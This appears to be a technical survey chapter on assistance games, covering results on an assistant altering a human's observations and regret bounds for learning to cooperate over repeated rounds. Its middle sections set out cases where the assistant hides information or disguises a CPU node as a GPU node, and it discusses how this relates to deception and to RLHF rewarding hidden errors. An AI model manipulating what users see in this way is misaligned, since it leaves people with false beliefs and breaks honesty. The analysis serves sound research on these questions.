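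Under the policy-level definition, R can also interfere by not taking an action that would have given H information without reducing the reward. Suppose R knows that a door is locked. If R tried the handle while H watched, she would learn this too, and the door would stay shut either way. Not trying the handle therefore counts as interference.

Even so, every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair without policy-level interference. To find one, we can take all the rules that R could use at a given step as part of an optimal pair and choose the one that leaves H least uncertain about the state on average. If another rule with the same effects were more informative, H could add noise to her observations and earn as much as before, so that rule would be optimal too. But it would leave her less uncertain than the chosen rule, which is a contradiction.

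This agrees with the rule that information never has negative value. Making R's whole policy more informative can't lower the best achievable reward, but making just one of its actions more informative can if the rest of the policy stays the same. For example, if R showed the full list on a day when version 1 was incompatible, an H who relied on R's filtering might install version 1.

The theorem guarantees only that such a pair exists. Other optimal pairs may still interfere, and the guaranteed pair may require H to behave in ways real people would not.

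### Altering a choice to learn a preference

R has a second reason to interfere when H has information that R needs but does nothing to communicate it. Emmons and colleagues say that H acts naively if she takes the action with the highest immediate reward whenever her action has no effect on the state. Like the expert demonstrator in the apprenticeship game, she never gives up reward to teach R.

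In their example, H chooses one of two computers, or nodes, in a cluster to run a job. A node may be built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs may be from AMD or Intel. H has a strong preference between GPU and CPU nodes and a weak one between AMD and Intel, and R knows neither preference. Later, R must choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. The right CPU brand is worth 1 in the first choice, and the right type of node is worth 10 in the second.

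Suppose the first two nodes are both CPU nodes, one from each brand. If R shows them as they are, H picks her favourite brand, and R learns nothing about whether she prefers GPUs. But R can make one of them look like a GPU node. H then picks the type she prefers, and R learns which type to choose later.

The table gives the average rewards when all of H's preferences are equally likely. They are calculated from the payoffs in the paper:

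| What R shows | How H chooses | First job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nodes as they are | Her favourite brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One node disguised as a GPU node | The type she prefers | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The nodes as they are | Node 1 if she prefers GPUs, node 2 if she prefers CPUs | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The disguise halves the reward for the first job because H can't tell which node has her favourite brand, but R no longer has to guess about the later job. If H acts naively, R's best response is to interfere, and this counts as interference at both levels.

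The last row is an optimal pair without interference. The earlier theorem guarantees that such a pair exists, since R has no private information in this game. But this pair depends on H ignoring the brands she can see and using her choice as a code for something else. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible unless H and R have agreed on the code. They prove that in every optimal pair in this game, either H doesn't act naively or R interferes.

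A channel from R to H makes no difference here because R has nothing to tell her, but if H could freely tell R her preference, R would not need to discover it by changing what she sees. With free channels in both directions, every game has an optimal pair in which H acts naively and takes her observations at face value, and R does not interfere at either level.

R could instead ask H which type she prefers. Emmons and colleagues agree that this is reasonable when R has only one decision to make, but they have in mind assistants that make many decisions, for which asking every time would be cumbersome. That is a good reason to limit questions, but a weak reason to skip this one, which would settle a choice worth 10. The case for interfering is stronger when H would find questions a nuisance or can't easily put her preferences into words.

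### Giving less information to a noisily rational human

The remaining incentive arises, even without private information, when H is Boltzmann-rational. This means she usually chooses the better action but is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake.

Suppose H has to run a command with one of two flags (settings). The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7. The four combinations of which flag is better and how much it is worth are equally likely. R can show H either the full manual or a short help page. She learns which flag is better from either one, but only the manual tells her by how much. If she sees only the help page, the better flag's expected value to her is (1 + 7)/2 = 4.

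A perfectly rational H would earn 4 with either document, because both identify the better flag. With β = 1, she chooses a flag worth v over one worth 0 with probability eᵛ/(eᵛ + 1):

| What H reads | Value of the better flag to her | Chance that she chooses it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short page | 4 | 98.2% | 3.928 |
| Full manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.994 |
| Full manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 |

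The two cases for the full manual are equally likely, so showing it yields an average of (6.994 + 0.731)/2, or about 3.86, compared with 3.93 for the short page. An H who reads the manual makes almost no mistakes when the difference is large, but chooses the wrong flag 27% of the time when she learns that it is small. An H who reads the short page doesn't know when the difference is small, so she is careful every time. R should therefore show her the short page, which is interference at both levels.

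In the calculation by Emmons and colleagues, H makes more mistakes with the manual only because she learns from it that some choices hardly matter. They explain the example by saying that the manual is more complicated and therefore easier to misread, but the Boltzmann formula doesn't include the document's length. A model of people overwhelmed by detail would need a separate term for the effort of reading.

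The advantage of the short page also depends on β. These values follow from the same formula:

| β | Short page | Full manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When H chooses almost at random, the manual is better, because learning that the difference is 7 improves her choice where it matters most. The short page becomes better when β reaches about 0.77, and its advantage eventually shrinks towards 0 as H approaches perfect rationality. The paper proves that more information helps or does no harm when β is small enough. It also argues that less information is better at high β if the extra information concerns only how much better the best action is, not which action is best.

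For any β, there is still a game in which R should interfere. Only the product of β and the rewards matters, so if β is 0.1, flags worth 10 and 70 recreate the example. Neither player has private information in this game, so free communication doesn't remove R's incentive to interfere. This incentive doesn't contradict the first theorem, which requires that H be able to ignore whatever she doesn't need, because a Boltzmann-rational H can't ignore how much is at stake.

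There is some evidence that altering people's observations can help them. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan built an assistant that learns how a user misjudges the state of the world, then changes what the user sees to make their beliefs more accurate. They tested it with 12 people on four tasks. In a spacecraft-landing game, the assistant learned to display a tilt that differed from the true one, and players did better. The researchers suggest that people may tend to underestimate tilt, so an exaggerated display corrects the error.

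In another task, players steered a car using delayed video, and the assistant replaced the old images with a prediction of the present scene. Unlike the short help page, which left out details, these changes aimed to make users' beliefs more accurate. The study suggests that an accurate display is not always the most useful for a person with a known bias, but it did not test whether people choose better when they know less about the stakes.

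### The product-choice experiment

Hiding the incompatible entries in the version list had no drawback, because H had no use for them. Emmons and colleagues used a simulated game to study cases where hiding something also destroys useful information.

H chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the shared payoff is the sum of the two for the product she chooses. H can see the first quality of every product. R can see the second quality of some products and can hide any product from H. H chooses among the visible products with Boltzmann probabilities based on the quality she can see. She draws no conclusions from R hiding a product.

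The researchers consider policies that always hide the same number of products, from 0 to 4. They prove that R should then hide the products whose second quality it expects to be lowest, counting any quality it can't see as 0.5. R knows nothing about the first quality, so as far as it can tell, H is equally likely to choose any remaining product. R therefore does best by leaving her the set with the highest average second quality.

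The average payoff for each setting is an estimate from 30,000 simulated games. In one set of simulations, R could see the second quality of two products, and β took nine values from 0.01 to 100. In another, the number of products whose second quality R could see varied from 0 to 5.

The paper presents the payoffs as graphs, but one can calculate them exactly for an H who chooses at random (β = 0) and for one who always chooses the best visible product. In the table, "R sees 2" means that R sees the second quality of two products:

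| Products hidden | Random H, R sees 2 | Rational H, R sees 0 | Rational H, R sees 2 | Rational H, R sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

For instance, if R sees the second qualities of two products and hides one product, the remaining four have an average second quality of 0.552. A rational H picks the one with the highest first quality, which averages 0.8, for an average total of 1.352.

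The simulations follow the same pattern. With β at 0.01, R should hide four products and in effect make the choice itself, even though it has less information than H. As H becomes more rational, R should hide fewer products, because hiding them wastes more of what she knows. If R has no private observations, each additional product it hides lowers the payoff. As R gains private observations, it should hide more products, but only up to a point.

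Hiding products is also a crude way to communicate. If R saw all five second qualities and could tell H what they were, a rational H would always choose the best product and earn about 1.48 on average. Hiding two or three products yields an average of only 1.42. R might do somewhat better if it could vary the number it hides according to what it sees, but the experiment did not allow this.

The study had no human participants. A real shopper might wonder why only two products were offered, or look elsewhere for the rest. Emmons and colleagues list tests with human subjects and other models of human decisions as future work.

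### Interference and deception

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because interference need not give H false beliefs. If R follows a fixed policy, and H knows both that policy and the rules of the game, she can treat R as part of her environment and update her beliefs by Bayes' rule, as in the assistance POMDP with the roles reversed. Her beliefs are then calibrated (whatever she considers 70% likely is true 70% of the time), so interference can leave her less certain but not systematically wrong.

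The condition is demanding. Suppose that a log shows an error message if an installation fails and nothing if it works, and that R hides all error messages. As before, the installation works half the time, and H's experiment earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. If H knows that R hides errors, an empty log leaves her 50% confident that the installation worked, and she sensibly doesn't run the experiment. If she thinks R never hides errors, she takes the empty log as proof of success, runs the experiment every time and loses 0.5 on average. R does the same thing in both cases, but H has a false belief only in the second.

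The paper weakens the condition by allowing H to have only a prior over R's possible policies, as long as the prior is calibrated. Suppose 20% of assistants hide errors and H knows this. An empty log then raises her belief in success to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%, so she runs the experiment. That figure is correct on average across all assistants, but if her own assistant hides errors, the true probability is 50%, and she will keep losing 0.5 on average until an experiment fails after an empty log and reveals that her assistant hides errors. If R's policy also changes between games, H has to know how it changes.

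Lang and colleagues consider the same condition for RLHF, that a person knows an assistant's precise policy and reasons about it perfectly, and call it unrealistic. They show that if evaluators met this condition, the work would on average be exactly as good as it looked to them, and RLHF would no longer reward hiding errors. The assumption that separates interference from deception would therefore also remove the reason deception was a concern in RLHF.

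This assumption is also in tension with the naive H in the paper's examples. An H who knows that R filters the list can install anything on it and still have accurate beliefs, but one who takes the list at face value will falsely believe that the hidden versions are unavailable. Lang and colleagues cite a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. If H doesn't know R's policy, hiding versions arguably fits this definition, even though she benefits. Disguising a CPU node fits it more clearly, because she wrongly thinks she has chosen a GPU node.

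Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could be open about when they interfere and let users override the interference. This would work well for the version list, where a note that R had left out incompatible versions would correct H's belief and let her ask to see them. It would not work for the disguised node, because if H knew that both nodes had CPUs, she would go back to choosing by brand and R would learn nothing about GPUs. R could still tell her in advance that it sometimes disguises nodes. Her beliefs would then be calibrated, and choosing the type she prefers would still make sense as long as the display was accurate often enough, but she would not know on any given day whether the node was disguised.

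## Learning to cooperate over repeated rounds

H and R might not need to know each other's policies at the start if they work together often enough to learn them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how two independent players come to use policies that suit each other. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues answer this for a pair that plays the same short game many times. They give one learning algorithm for H and another for R, and prove an upper bound on the reward the pair loses while learning.

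### The repeated game

Before play begins, nature fixes a list of preferences θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_T, one for each of T rounds. The list can follow any pattern. Each round t then has three steps:

1. H observes θₜ and takes an action aᴴ.
2. R sees aᴴ but not θₜ, and responds with an action aᴿ.
3. Both receive the reward r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θₜ), a number between 0 and 1, and both see it.

For example, suppose H works upstairs and can ring a bell once or twice. R is in the kitchen and can bring coffee, tea, cocoa or mocha. H wants coffee, tea or cocoa, and the right drink earns 1. Mocha, which mixes coffee and cocoa, earns 0.6 when she wants either one. Any other drink earns 0.

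The rules differ from those of the 2016 game in several ways:

| | 2016 game | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Reward parameter | One θ for the whole game | A new θ in each round |
| World state | Changes with the players' actions | None |
| Order of play | Both act at once | H acts, then R responds |
| Rewards | R's policy can't use them | R sees the reward after each round |
| Prior over θ | Both players know it | None |
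| Plan | An optimal pair assumes that the players coordinate before H sees θ | The players start without one |

Because θ changes, R needs to learn what one ring and two rings mean rather than what H wants in general, and it can use the rewards to check its guesses. H learns more than R from each round because she knows θₜ and can calculate what any other pair of actions would have earned. R sees only the reward for the actions they took.

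### Assistance regret

A policy for H now maps each θ to an action, and a policy for R maps each human action to a response. Let r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θ) be the reward when both follow their policies and H wants θ. The assistance regret of a sequence of play is

max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πᴴₜ, πᴿₜ; θₜ)

where πᴴₜ and πᴿₜ are the policies that the players use in round t. The maximum is over all pairs of policies that stay the same throughout, so the first term is what the best fixed pair would have earned on the same list of preferences. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, in which case the average loss per round shrinks towards 0.

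The approximate version multiplies the first term by a number α between 0 and 1:

α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πᴴₜ, πᴿₜ; θₜ)

Suppose that in ten rounds H wants coffee five times, cocoa four times and tea once. The best fixed pair uses one ring for coffee and two for cocoa, ignores tea, and earns 9. If H and R earn 6 while learning, their regret is 3. The main results instead measure regret against a fraction α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, of the optimum. Here that comes to 5.69, so their approximate regret is −0.31. Sublinear approximate regret is a much weaker guarantee than sublinear regret, since it allows H and R to lose up to 37% of the best achievable reward forever.

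### From pairs of policies to sets of responses

With N possible preferences, M_H human actions and M_A responses, the number of policy pairs is

M_H^N × M_A^(M_H)

For ten preferences and four actions each, this is 4¹⁰ × 4⁴ = 268,435,456. The count grows exponentially, like the number of decision rules the imaginary coordinator had to search.

To separate computation from coordination, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first imagine a central planner who chooses both policies before each round and learns θ afterwards. The planner only has to choose R's policy, because once R's response to each human action is fixed, H's best policy is to pick the action that leads to the highest reward for her θ. This leaves 4⁴ = 256 policies in the example, although the number is still exponential in M_H.

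One can write R's policy as a set S of pairs (aᴴ, aᴿ), with at most one pair for each human action. The value of the set when H wants θ is

V_θ(S) = max r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), over the pairs in S

and the value of an empty set is 0. This function is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns: a new pair never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. The reason is simple. A new pair adds value only by the amount it improves on the best pair H already has, and the more pairs she has, the better that one is likely to be.

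In the ten rounds with the bell, the totals for some of R's policies are:

| R's responses | Coffee (5 rounds) | Cocoa (4 rounds) | Tea (1 round) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocha only | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Coffee only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mocha and coffee | 5 | 2.4 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Coffee and tea | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Coffee and cocoa | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

Bringing coffee adds 5 if R has no other response, but only 2 if R already brings mocha for the other signal. H would have accepted mocha on coffee days, so coffee is worth only 0.4 more to her on each one.

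### Why the guarantee is 63%

The simplest way to maximize a submodular function is a greedy algorithm, which here goes through the human actions in turn and gives each the response that adds the most value. In the bell example, a greedy planner assigns mocha to one ring, because 5.4 is more than 5. It then assigns coffee to two rings and ends with 7.4, or 82% of the optimum.

The greedy method can do worse when the human actions are not interchangeable. Golovin, Krause and Streeter (2014), in *Online Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint with Application to Learning Assignments*, study the same structure in online advertising, where a website assigns one ad to each position on a page. Alice wants ad 1 but only looks at the top position. Bob wants ad 2 and looks at every position, and he searches slightly more often than Alice. A greedy website puts ad 2 at the top for Bob, so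 Alice never sees ad 1. The website earns just over half of what it would earn with ad 1 at the top and ad 2 below. On problems of this kind, the greedy method always achieves at least half of the best possible result.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues obtain the better share of 1 − 1/e with a method from Si Salem, Özcan and colleagues (2023), in *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization*. The planner works with a mixture, which gives each response to each signal a probability, and replaces V_θ with a smoother function of these probabilities. Let c be the total probability of coffee over the two signals, and m the total for mocha. When H wants coffee, the smoother value is

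0.4 × min(1, c) + 0.6 × min(1, c + m)

The first term is the extra 0.4 that only coffee provides, and the second is the 0.6 that either drink provides. The function is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a poor local peak. After each round, the planner can adjust the mixture using standard methods whose regret grows only as √T.

The planner still has to turn the mixture into a definite policy, which may lose some value. If each of two signals brings coffee with probability 1/2, then c is 1, and the smoother function gives an H who wants coffee the full value of 1. But if R draws the two responses independently, neither is coffee a quarter of the time, so the true chance that she can get coffee is 0.75. With k signals that each bring coffee with probability 1/k, the chance is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is 0.651 for ten signals and approaches 1 − 1/e as k grows. Si Salem and colleagues use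 rounding methods that keep at least 1 − 1/e of the value on average.

The share is a worst-case guarantee. In experiments on five other problems, including choosing whom to influence in a social network, Si Salem and colleagues' method always earned more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum, and usually nearly all of it.

### Why no efficient algorithm can guarantee more

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that improving on this share would require solving a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. Their proof uses the maximum coverage problem, in which the goal is to choose k sets from a given collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. In the corresponding assistance game, each element is a preference, and each set is a response that satisfies the preferences in it. H has k signals, which don't affect the reward, so R can use k different responses. The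 best policy pair then satisfies exactly the preferences that the best k sets cover.

In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets cover everything from those in which no k sets cover much more than 63%. A learning algorithm that guaranteed a larger share would eventually distinguish the two kinds of collection. One could run it on randomly drawn preferences and check whether any policy it tried earned more than 63%.

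The theorem therefore shows that, unless RP = NP, for every α above 1 − 1/e no algorithm that takes polynomial time per round can achieve a regret that is polynomial in N, M_H and M_A and grows more slowly than T by some fixed power. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it may sometimes answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes", but never the reverse. Few computer scientists expect RP to equal NP.

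The obstacle is purely computational, since it applies equally to a planner who controls both players. It also depends on signals being scarce. If H could send a different signal for every preference without losing reward, she could reveal θ exactly, and finding the best response to each preference would be easy. In a game as small as the one with the bell, a planner can compare all 16 of R's policies.

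### A stable human and an adaptive assistant

Without a central planner, H and R have to find matching policies on their own. Two players who adjust at the same time can keep failing to match, as in the office game when each adopts the code the other has just dropped. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by giving the players different roles. H runs the central planner's algorithm herself, using only the preferences she has had so far, and plays her half of the pair it chooses. She ignores what R does, and R learns her code by trial and error.

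R's algorithm keeps a separate learner for each human action, so one learns what to bring after one ring and another what to bring after two. It uses the reward to update only the learner for the action H just took. R doesn't need to know the reward function, the possible preferences or how H chooses.

The learners must be able to follow changes in her code. Suppose one ring means coffee for the first half of the game and cocoa for the second. A learner with low ordinary regret only has to do as well as the best single response, which is to bring mocha throughout and earn 0.6 per round. Low *tracking* regret is stricter because it compares the learner with a sequence of responses that may change a given number of times. One such sequence is coffee followed by cocoa, which would earn 1 per round.

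The total regret then splits into two main parts:

assistance regret ≤ planner's regret + R's tracking regret over the planner's switches

The first part is what the pair would lose even if R always knew its half of the plan. The second is the loss from R having to discover its half, which rises with every switch because R has to learn again. There is also a small term for the unlikely event that the planner switches more often than expected.

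H should therefore change her code rarely. Her algorithm usually keeps the same mixture from one round to the next, and it draws the random numbers for rounding only once, at the start. If it drew new ones each round, the code could change every round even if the mixture stayed the same.

### The two regret bounds

H's algorithm switches about √T times, ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions. R's tracking regret grows as the square root of T times the number of switches, which is √(T × √T) = T^(3/4). This gives the first theorem: both players have polynomial-time algorithms whose regret against a 1 − 1/e share of the optimum is of the order

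M_H^(5/4) M_A^(3/4) T^(3/4) log(M_A T) + M_A M_H √T

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues write in their abstract that the assistant can use any no-regret algorithm, but their theorem requires one with the best possible rate of *tracking* regret.

The second theorem reduces the growth to √T, up to logarithms, if H and R agree before they start on a map from sequences of human actions to policies for R, and on a random string of human actions drawn after nature has fixed the preferences. When H's algorithm switches, she plays the string as an alert, spells out R's new policy using the map, and then returns to normal play. With four actions each and a million rounds, the alert takes 20 rounds and the policy takes 4. H ignores her preferences during these 24 rounds, so the pair may get no reward, but R doesn't have to learn the new code by trial and error. The chance that H ever plays the string by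 accident is at most one in a million.

This agreement is much smaller than a full plan, since neither player needs to know in advance which code H will use. But it is still an arbitrary convention, which strangers would not share. No one yet knows whether any algorithms can reach √T without such a convention.

To halve the average loss per round, the pair needs about 16 times as many rounds at the slower rate and 4 times as many at the faster one. Both bounds describe long-run growth and give little information about short games. With ten preferences, four actions each, natural logarithms, and the unstated constants in the formulas set to 1, the first bound falls below the regret of earning nothing only after more than 200 billion rounds, and the second only after about 80 million. Actual learning may be far faster than these bounds imply, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

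Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call the √T rate optimal, apart from logarithmic factors, based on a game in which H has only one action. R guesses the result of a coin toss each round, and the coin is biased by about 1/(2√T) towards either heads or tails. R needs on the order of T rounds to learn which, and until then it loses about 1/√T on average each time it guesses the less likely side, for a total loss of order √T. This proves the limit for ordinary regret. The theorems use an approximate version that compares R with only 63% of the optimal value. R could have no regret by that measure if it guessed at random in this game, so the example does not rule out faster rates for the approximate version.

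### Preferences that react to the players

All these guarantees assume that nature fixes the preferences before play. If nature can choose each θ after seeing how H and R have played so far, regret can grow in proportion to T whatever algorithms they use.

In the bell example with three drinks, two signals and no mocha, H can get a particular drink more than half the time only if at least one signal brings it with a probability above 1/2. Each signal can do this for only one drink, so at least one of the three arrives no more than half the time when H wants it. In every round, nature picks such a drink, so the pair earns at most 1/2 per round on average. In hindsight, a fixed code for the two most frequent drinks would have earned an average of at least 2/3, so the regret over T rounds is at least T/6. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the regret is at least (M_H − 1)/(2M_H + 2) ×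 T whenever there are more preferences than signals.

This result also concerns ordinary regret. With three drinks, the approximate standard requires only 63% of 2/3, or 0.42, which the pair can beat. The same argument shows that the pair cannot meet that standard once H has four signals and five possible preferences, because 63% of 4/5 is just over 1/2. The argument also assumes that H and R randomize separately. If they could secretly agree in each round on which drink to leave out, every drink would arrive two-thirds of the time.

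People react to what they get, even though few choose their drinks to frustrate an assistant. The theorems do not cover someone who wants tea because R has brought coffee three days in a row.

### The demands on the human

H has a harder task than R, which is the reverse of what one would want from an assistant. R needs only trial and error, while H has to know the reward function, maintain a mixture over all of R's possible responses and sample from a complicated distribution to decide when to change her code. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it infeasible to program both players with a set policy, and programming H with a set learning algorithm is hardly more realistic. R also has to see the reward after every round, so in practice H must report how satisfied she is or show it in a way R can measure.

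R's half of the algorithm is still useful when the person doesn't run hers. If her habits are stable and she doesn't react to R, R's learners will approach the best response to those habits. How much the pair earns depends on what the habits reveal. If H rings once for coffee and twice for anything else, R will learn to bring coffee and cocoa respectively, which earns the full 9 in every ten rounds. If she always rings once, the best R can do is bring mocha every time, which earns 5.4, less than the 5.69 needed for a 63% share.
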